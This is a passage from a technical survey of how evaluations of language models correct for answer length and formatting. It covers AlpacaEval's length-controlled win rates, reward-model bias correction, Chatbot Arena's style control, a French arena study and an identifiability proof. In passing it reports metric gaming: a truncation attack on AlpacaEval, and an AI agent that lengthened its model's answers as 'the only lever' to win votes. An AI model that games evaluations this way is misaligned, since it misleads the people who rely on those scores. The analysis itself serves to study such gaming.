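AlpacaEval's regression uses one length coefficient for all of a model's answers, so it corrects for length the same way whether the prompt asks for a capital city or a business plan. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the correction should depend on the question. They contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect users to want detail, with a specific question about what makes garlic spicy.

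They built a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. A third component reads the prompt x and decides how much weight w the length output should have:

reward(x, answer) = quality(x, answer) + w(x) · length reward(x, answer).

On a set of human comparisons between answers, an ordinary reward model picked the answer people preferred 62.2% of the time. Two methods that suppressed the effect of length for every question scored lower, at 59.1% and 57.9%. A version that treated length differently depending on the question reached 63.2%.

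The uniform methods made more mistakes on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data and fewer on length-neutral data. But Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so this contrast partly follows from the sorting. The loss in overall accuracy is also ambiguous, because those methods may have discarded useful information about completeness or may have stopped imitating a human bias towards length.

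Bu and colleagues also trained language models with these reward models. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the model trained with the question-dependent version beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time. Its answers were shorter on average (228 against 261), so a judge's preference for length can't easily explain the result. Letting the correction vary by question is sensible in principle, but someone still has to decide which questions need long answers, and a model that learns this from human choices will also learn any bias in them.

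### Correcting reward scores

The AlpacaEval regression needs many models' answers to the same instructions. Huang and colleagues developed a correction for reward models that needs only a collection of scored answers. They assume that an answer's reward r is the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on its length:

r(answer) = r*(answer) + b(length).

They estimate b as the typical reward of answers of similar length, using a regression that gives the nearest lengths the most weight, and subtract this estimate from each score. The reward model doesn't have to be retrained, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

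Huang and colleagues tried the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Where that is false, it also removes real differences in quality. The benefit depends on how often the better answer is also the longer one, which may explain why a uniform correction helped on RewardBench but lowered accuracy in Bu and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues offer an adjustable constant that lets an evaluator remove only part of the estimated bias, but choosing its value requires other evidence.

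They also used the corrected rewards in preference training, with two language models and two reward models. The table shows the combinations with the smallest and largest losses on eight tests with known answers, in areas such as knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

| Model and measure | Before preference training | Ordinary rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
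| Llama-3-8B, average of eight tests | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 63.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, average of eight tests | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

Correcting the rewards gave better results on both measures than using them uncorrected. But the pattern that Feuer and colleagues found remained. Length-controlled win rates were more than 20 points higher than before preference training, while test scores were lower. Llama's answers became slightly shorter, so length can't explain its higher win rate.

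### Use in 2025 and 2026

The metric remains common in research on preference training, mostly with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both use it as their primary AlpacaEval measure. It has also spread to other tasks. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the length-controlled win rate is within one or two points of the raw win rate, probably because translations of the same text tend to have similar lengths.

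The standard set-up is no longer available, however. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for the original version of GPT-4 Turbo, in March and October 2026, and both have passed. Evaluators can reuse the stored baseline answers, but they need a different judge. OpenAI will also shut down two of the usual replacements, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in January 2027. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, still reports scores from the original judge, alongside figures from an older paper.

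Other researchers have changed the procedure. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but uses an older OpenAI model as the baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports only raw win rates and tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) corrects for length as the second version of Arena-Hard does, by adding length to a Bradley–Terry model. These scores may be useful within one study, but they shouldn't be compared across studies.

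Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that preference training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the 41.4% of a Llama model almost nine times its size. But GPT-4o had also rated the training answers, written some of them, and supplied the baseline answers in the evaluation. The small model may have learned GPT-4o's preferences, and correcting for length wouldn't remove that effect. Tsai and colleagues point out that the correlation of 0.98 applies to the original judge and baseline, not to theirs. They also warn that AlpacaEval's very small standard error for the controlled score measures the fit of the regression, not sampling error, so it can't be used to tell whether two models differ.

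A change of test and judge can reverse the apparent effect of preference training. *LSC-DPO* re-evaluated several publicly released Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the one trained only on example answers, although the same methods had looked beneficial on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench remained the study's main evaluations after this result. Arena-Hard has more technical questions, so the judge may not be the only cause of the reversal.

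## Adjusting rankings of human votes for style

Length-controlled win rates correct the verdicts of a judge model. In August 2024, Li and colleagues adapted the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena and called it style control. The method estimates how strongly differences in style predict the vote, then gives each model the score it would have if those differences were zero.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

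An ordinary arena score comes from a logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data, and each model has a column containing 1 if it answered on the left, −1 if it answered on the right and 0 if it took no part. The fitted weight on a model's column is its strength score s. Style control adds a column for each difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

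The four features in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the original announcement, are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. If f(A) and f(B) are the two answers' values for a feature, then

z = [f(A) − f(B)] / [f(A) + f(B)],

rescaled so that its standard deviation across votes is 1. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a value of 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The ratio works less well for markdown, because one bold phrase against none gives a value of 1, and so does thirty against none.

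The regression estimates the strength scores and the style coefficients γ together. If models win more often in the comparisons where their answers are unusually long, the regression attributes part of their success to length. All models share the same style coefficients, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
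|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two equally strong models give answers with the same amount of markdown, but one answer is one standard deviation longer. The longer answer's chance of winning is σ(0.249), or about 56%, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead on the usual leaderboard scale. If it also has one standard deviation more of each kind of markdown, its chance rises only to 58%.

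The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, while the coefficient for length hardly changes when formatting features such as lists are added. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes some of the association between length and votes. The coefficient for length could be too high for the same reason, since longer answers may also be more complete and the regression doesn't include completeness.

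### Which models moved

The table shows some models' ranks in August 2024 before and after adjustment for all four features. The second column of ranks covers only votes on hard prompts. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
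| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The announcement describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. The two models in the table that fell were small versions of larger products, which suggests that they had learned their developers' style better than they had learned to solve problems, though the ranks alone can't confirm this. LMSYS began by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when "anecdotal experience" suggested otherwise, so the new order agreed with what many people already believed. This agreement makes the adjustment more plausible, but it isn't an independent test of whether the adjustment works.

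A feature with a small coefficient can change a model's rank substantially if the model uses that feature much more or less than other models do. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for markdown alone raised it to 8th.

### Tone, emojis and a new default

On 22 April 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, announced that it was extending its style adjustment to tone and emojis (LMArena, 2025). It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added the tones and the number of emojis to the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

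Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones and 78% of those with negative ones. These are simple win rates, so they also reflect which models tend to sound cheerful. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. When a user asks for a roast, a harsh tone is part of the substance, so adjusting for tone would remove credit for following the instruction.

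Style control started as an option, but it has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). People who look up a model's rank therefore see the adjusted score unless they change the setting. However, the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

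In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to the regression to correct for this. This adjustment is easier to justify than one for length, because an answer's position on the screen can't make it more complete or accurate.

### Votes on a French arena

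Zilinskas and colleagues did a more detailed analysis with votes from the French arena Compar:IA. Anyone can use the site without an account and can have a conversation of several turns before voting (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Schools and universities use the site widely, so its voters may differ from Arena's.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. In 11% of the conversations, the user carried on after voting, so the researchers measured only the text visible at the time of the vote. For each feature, they used the raw difference between the two answers, not the proportional difference that Arena uses, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't comparable with Arena's.

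The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature raises the odds of winning. All estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers. The last column comes from a joint model that also includes length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
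| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds mean a 53% chance. The joint model uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. On those votes, the estimate for bold text is +20.4% when the model includes only formatting features, so the drop to +11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

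Bold text has the strongest association with votes of the five features, but the estimates depend heavily on which other features are in the model. Answers with more bold text also tend to be longer and have more lists, which makes the association for each feature hard to estimate separately. The table therefore doesn't show how adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer would affect votes.

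Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive association in the joint model, at +16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure almost unrelated to an answer's total length. An answer's vocabulary could be varied because its wording is elegant, but also because it covers more points or uses precise technical terms. Removing the contribution of varied vocabulary from the score may therefore remove some credit for substance.

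The value of formatting also depended on the task. Code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests, which explains why their overall effect was close to zero. Bold text had a positive association in eight of nine kinds of task, but for translation the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The researchers sorted the requests with simple, unvalidated keyword rules, so these results are tentative. They still illustrate a problem with using one coefficient for every prompt, since a code block that is useful in a programming answer would be out of place in a letter.

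### Longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer. In those votes, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1%, compared with 7.4% when the user had asked more than one question. The drop was similar in the joint model, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The association with varied vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

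Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues may matter most when voters know little else about the models. After several turns, voters have also seen whether each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. If the suggestion is right, the influence of formatting would fade as voters learned more, which would ease the worry that formatting fools them.

Users decided whether to continue a conversation, so votes from short and long conversations may differ in more than length. People who ask follow-up questions may have harder problems or read more carefully from the start. The pattern was nearly the same when the researchers let the effect of formatting vary by subject, so differences in subject are an unlikely explanation. Randomly adding or removing bold text in short and long conversations would be a proper test.

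### Does the adjusted ranking track capability better?

Adjusting for style changed the French ranking considerably. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for the full set of features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

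These changes show that the ranking is sensitive to style, but they don't show which version is more accurate. If formatting mainly distracts voters from quality, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to the results of capability tests that don't use votes. But if better models also tend to organise their answers better, the adjustment could move the ranking further from those results.

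Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with seven such measures. For each measure, they found the models that also appeared in the arena and calculated the measure's rank correlation with the original ranking, the ranking adjusted for formatting, and the fully adjusted ranking. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the matched models 10,000 times. The last column gives the change in correlation after adjusting for formatting, with its 95% interval.

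| Capability measure | Models matched | Original | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted | Change with formatting adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
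| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Adjusting for formatting didn't raise the correlation with any of the seven measures. Every interval includes zero, though the one for FrontierMath barely does. Full adjustment lowered the correlation with six measures and raised it with one, Aider Polyglot, where only ten models matched.

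Adjustment may make the ranking worse, but seven falls out of seven are weaker evidence of this than they would be if the tests were independent. If they were, and each was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of seven falls would be 1 in 128. But many of the same models appear in several rows, all the rankings come from the same votes, and the Epoch index itself combines many benchmarks, so the seven results are closer to a few overlapping measurements than to seven separate ones.

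The test is most informative for the Epoch index and GPQA Diamond, which have the most matched models. For these two, the intervals make a large improvement unlikely, at least among the matched models. The other tests have only 10 to 17 models, so they could have missed a substantial change in either direction. Some of the models that moved furthest on the live leaderboard, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, are missing from the main comparison, so the test can't show whether raising GPT-5.3 to first place was right.

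Worse agreement with benchmarks after adjusting for style doesn't prove that formatting was a sign of quality, just as better agreement wouldn't prove that it was a bias. Models that used more formatting tended to have higher original ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Suppose developers of capable models also train them to use bold text, and voters simply like how it looks. Votes would then favour capable models partly for an irrelevant reason, and removing that preference could lower the ranking's correlation with capability, given the other noise in the votes.

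The benchmarks also measure only part of an answer's substance. Most of them test science, mathematics or coding, while Compar:IA's users often ask for advice, explanations or help with writing. Adjusting for style could make the ranking a better guide to the quality of that advice without improving its agreement with FrontierMath.

The study therefore doesn't support treating a style-adjusted ranking as a better measure of capability than the original, but it doesn't show that the original is better either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

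### The same four features with different voters

The style coefficients in *RSI Arena* can be compared more directly with Arena's because they are based on the same features and proportional differences. Ten AI agents each fine-tuned the same base model from NVIDIA. People at a research conference and online then compared the agents' models with one another and with NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. The table gives the style coefficients from both stages, with 95% intervals, beside those LMSYS published in 2024, all rounded to two decimal places.

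| Feature | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

The estimates for length are consistent with Arena's figure, but lists mattered far more to these voters. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero within two weeks, although the intervals overlap. Huang and colleagues had only 795 usable votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second, so some of the variation is noise. One standard deviation can also represent a different amount of formatting in each arena, because the models differ. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't use coefficients from one arena to correct votes in another.

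Style control clearly changed the first-stage ratings. NVIDIA's own version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 before the adjustment, but the two were almost level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095. The gap between the best and worst agent-trained models narrowed from 365 points to 208.

As in the French study, adjusting the ratings for style didn't clearly make them track capability more closely. The correlation between the ratings and progress on 12 benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second stage, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.30. With ten models, that difference is far too small to be meaningful.

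### Training a model to win votes

In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, the agents developing models each received between 213 and 276 comparisons, with no explanation of what the data showed. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. Others used the votes to find problems of substance, such as incomplete answers, unnecessary refusals and repetition.

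The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 points below. But on the benchmarks, it closed only another 4 percentage points of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. The longer answers may have been much more useful in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, since a 61-token reply often leaves out something the user wanted. Or the style adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of such a large change in length.

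Large companies have had far more votes to learn from. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose authors include several researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company whose models appear more often sees more of the questions people ask and the answers they prefer. Questions also recur; 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

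To estimate how much this access helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps. They took 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from arena conversations and the rest from Cohere's usual mix. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from Chatbot Arena users. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

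| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the knowledge score fell slightly. The arena data evidently didn't make the model more knowledgeable in general, but the experiment doesn't show that the data taught only style. The model may have learned the layout and tone that win comparisons, or it may have learned to give better answers to the kinds of question that arena users ask, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect.

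LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment contains no human votes, because a judge model scores Arena-Hard. The objection is correct, so the 112% figure isn't an estimate of the gain on the arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* justifies using Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with the arena's rankings. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training one model on arena data would raise both scores by the same amount.

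The two sides also disagree about private testing. Arena allowed companies to test several versions of an unreleased model anonymously and publish only the result for the version they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before releasing Llama 4. Each version's score is partly luck, so the best of many scores tends to be too high. LMArena replies that this adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also denies favouring large companies and says it lets any developer test as many versions as its systems can handle. In September 2025, Arena began marking scores from private tests as "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes.

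New votes correct for lucky results, but not for a style that voters prefer. If a company tests 27 versions of a model and releases the one with the most appealing style, that version will keep winning when new people vote. LMArena argues that any significant gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That is true if an improvement means an answer that voters prefer, but such a gain doesn't show that the model has become more accurate or more capable.

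In the best-known case, Llama 4, Meta entered a different version in the arena from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. The customised version was the experimental Maverick model that fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, so part of its lead was associated with its cheerful style.

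A developer can get around such an adjustment by training for qualities it doesn't include. For example, Arena's original four features don't cover vocabulary, but in the joint model of Compar:IA votes, varied vocabulary was a stronger predictor than bold text. Reinforcement learning on votes would reward any such quality, even if neither the developer nor the arena had measured it.

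## What statistical adjustment can and cannot separate

Even an evaluator who measured every relevant feature of style might not be able to tell from votes how much of a model's success came from style and how much from quality. This is a problem of identification, which is about whether a quantity can be determined from the available kind of data, however much of it is collected. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that data from one common kind of comparison can't separate the contributions of style and quality.

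### Three explanations for the same verdicts

In their set-up, a judge compares answers from a fixed pool. Each answer has an unknown quality θ and one style value x, for example 0 if it is terse and 1 if it is elaborate. The probability that the judge prefers answer A, shown first, to answer B is

P = σ( θ(A) − θ(B) + c · [x(A) − x(B)] + κ ),

where c is the effect of style and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. This is the formula for style control, with answers in place of models. The proof takes three lines:

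1. Choose any number δ, replace every quality θ with θ + δx, and replace c with c − δ.
2. The difference in quality rises by δ · [x(A) − x(B)], and the style term falls by the same amount.
3. The changes cancel, so the probability of every verdict stays the same.

Verdicts therefore determine only each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx (up to a constant), and the position preference κ, provided the judge sees pairs in both orders. They can't separate θ from cx. For example, the table gives three accounts of one terse answer and one elaborate answer.

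| Quality of terse answer | Quality of elaborate answer | Style effect | Apparent qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 and 2 |

Three accounts predict that a terse answer and an elaborate one will each win half the time if the judge has no position preference. In the first, the terse answer is better but the judge overrates elaboration. In the second, the answers are equally good. In the third, the elaborate answer is better but the judge penalizes elaboration.

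Comparing the two answers with a third doesn't help. If the third is elaborate and has an apparent quality of 1, it loses to each of the others 73% of the time, and its real quality could still be 0, 1 or 2.

### Why more votes don't help

More votes give a more precise estimate of each win probability, but they cannot separate the accounts, which all imply the same probabilities. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real verdicts from four judge models. They fixed the style effect at a range of values, re-estimated the qualities each time, and checked how well the result fitted the verdicts. In all 48 pools, the fit was identical to four decimal places whatever the style effect. The largest pools had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but contained no more information about the style effect.

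As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, statisticians have long known that if every item has its own free score, that score can absorb the effect of any fixed trait of the item. Their contribution is to show that people adjust judge models for style as if they had learned the size of the bias from the data.

### How an assumption chooses the answer

Software can still return a single estimate if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues' prior favours small differences in quality and small style effects. Among all the accounts that fit equally well, it selects the one with

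c = λN · Cov(φ, x) / [ λN · Var(x) + 1/τ² ],

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, λ is how strongly the prior pulls the qualities together, and τ is how large a style effect it allows. When τ is large, c is close to the difference in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers. The method therefore attributes the whole average advantage of elaborate answers to bias. That is correct if they are no better on average, but otherwise it removes real quality.

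In the two-answer example, the apparent qualities are equal, so this formula gives a style effect of zero and equal adjusted scores. If the first account is true, the adjustment has missed both the judge's bias and the fact that the terse answer is better.

The R package *BradleyTerry2* can model a competitor's ability as a weighted sum of known traits plus a random error. This lets the weights be estimated, but in this setting it requires assuming that the part of quality that style doesn't explain is unrelated to style.

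Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, also warn that penalizing large coefficients produces an answer without solving the problem. In their example, two model families each supply one candidate and one judge, and both judges choose each candidate half the time. The candidates may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first candidate may be better, but its own family's judge is biased against it and the other judge is biased towards the second candidate. An unbiased judge would choose the first candidate 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A judge from a third family would distinguish the two cases, because neither candidate belongs to its family.

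### What an arena can estimate

The proof assumes that each item has one fixed style value, but the items in an arena are models, whose answers vary in style. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that item scores can absorb fixed traits and recommends using traits that vary between comparisons. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the formal condition that the trait columns must not duplicate information in the competitor columns.

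Presumably, an arena can estimate a length coefficient unless the models' lengths are effectively fixed relative to each other, as when one model always writes exactly 200 tokens more than another. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons when their answers are equally long, and in 70% when A's answer is one standard deviation longer. The models' strength scores are the same in both groups, so the regression attributes the difference to length. A's log-odds of winning rise from 0.41 to 0.85, so the coefficient is 0.44 per standard deviation.

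Votes can determine this coefficient, but it may not equal the causal effect of length, because A's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones in other ways. Li and colleagues described their arena analysis as observational for this reason and planned randomised trials. Arena gave the same warning about its adjustment for tone, since cheerful answers might also be better in other ways.

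Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside an ordinary chat application. Its regression adjusts for length, markdown and loading time. Slower answers were more likely to win. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but says that unmeasured causes could also explain the result. For instance, a model may take longer when it reasons more carefully. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If its slower answers were better because of the extra reasoning, this adjustment removed credit for substance.

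The truncation attack on AlpacaEval is designed to produce a misleading coefficient by shortening only a model's weak answers. Another simple correction, which calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averages them, was even easier to exploit. Dubois and colleagues found that the attack raised this average by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the length-controlled win rate with its penalty.

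### Differences within and between models

Style control estimates a coefficient from variation within models, then uses the same coefficient to adjust for differences between models. If model C's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than model D's, a length coefficient of 0.44 reduces C's lead by about 0.44.

Using a length correction estimated on one model to adjust another model's scores assumes that extra length has the same effect for both. One model's longer answers may cover more of the question, while another model may write at length because preference training taught it to repeat itself. Even a randomised experiment on the first model's answers wouldn't necessarily give the right correction for the second.

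Arena votes alone can't test the assumption. This is an inference from Xu and colleagues' proof, not a result they report. Each model's average length is fixed, so its strength score can absorb any separate effect of that average. Variation within models solves this problem for individual answers, but not for explaining differences between models.

The French arena data show how much the association between style and winning can differ between models and within a single model. When Zilinskas and colleagues ignored which model wrote each answer, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in sentence length with 23.7% higher odds. When they added a term for each model, the figures fell to 11.0% and 2.3%. On the log-odds scale, this removed about 60% of the association with bold text and 90% of the association with sentence length.

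Models that write longer sentences tend to win more votes, but a given model gains little when its sentences are longer than usual. Voters may like those models for their longer sentences or for something else, and the regression can't be used to determine which.

A single coefficient can also hide large differences between groups of answers. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, perhaps because extra text is more likely to fill a gap in a short answer. Lists raised the odds by 13.8% in comparisons between the lowest-rated models but lowered them by 5.4% among the highest-rated.

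The change in a model's rating after the adjustment correlated at −0.98 with how much formatting the model used. This confirms only that the regression lowered the ratings of models with heavy formatting, as intended.

### When correction helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues use a prior that assumes quality and style are uncorrelated. They ran simulations to find out how strongly the two can be correlated before the correction does more harm than good. The simulated judge favoured elaborate answers, and they measured success by recall, the share of the truly best answers that the ranking put at the top.

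The benefit of adjusting for style fell steadily as the correlation between quality and style rose, and eventually became a loss. The correlation at which it became a loss was 0.22 with a weak style effect of 0.5 and 0.60 with a strong effect of 3, because removing a larger bias can make up for losing more real quality. It also rose from 0.22 with 15 answers to 0.52 with 60. Changing the prior made little difference.

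No universal threshold exists, and an evaluator can't measure the correlation without some independent information about quality. Correcting an unbiased judge also does harm, lowering recall from 86% to 79% in the simulation.

The correction helped on LLMBar, whose misleading pairs include worse answers that look better. On the largest misleading group, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was right only 13% of the time. Adjusting for length and markdown raised the judge's accuracy from 58% to 86%. On the misleading pairs that researchers wrote by hand, accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, and on ordinary pairs it fell only from 94% to 93%.

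Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using the right answers for some pairs and tested it on others. The result shows that length and formatting had biased the judge, but not that anyone could have detected the bias from its verdicts alone.

Correcting for length lowered recall on two other datasets. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and the longer summaries tended to score higher. Recall there fell from 52% to 43% after the correction. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall of the best two fell from 58% to 52%.

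The loss on Nectar is weaker evidence that the correction removed real quality. GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings and rewarded detail, so the correction may have removed a bias that the reference shared. The human scores in SummEval could also include a preference for length, but they come from a different kind of rater.

### Fifteen judges

To measure bias where quality was known, Xu and colleagues used their bank of true and false statements to build pools of 30 overviews of the Moon, some of them with the content-free elaboration. Five overviews in each pool were fully correct. The judges chose which of two overviews was "more accurate and complete".

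The table shows ten of the fifteen judges. Recall is the share of the five correct answers that appear in the ranking's top five.

| Judge | Pools | Style coefficient | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |
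| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

The prior still determines these coefficients, but its assumption is reasonable here because the experimenters made style almost unrelated to quality. Five cheap judges were strongly biased towards elaboration, and correction raised their recall by 20 to 32 percentage points. The weakest judge, DeepSeek-Coder, could barely distinguish true statements from false ones, so correction could recover little.

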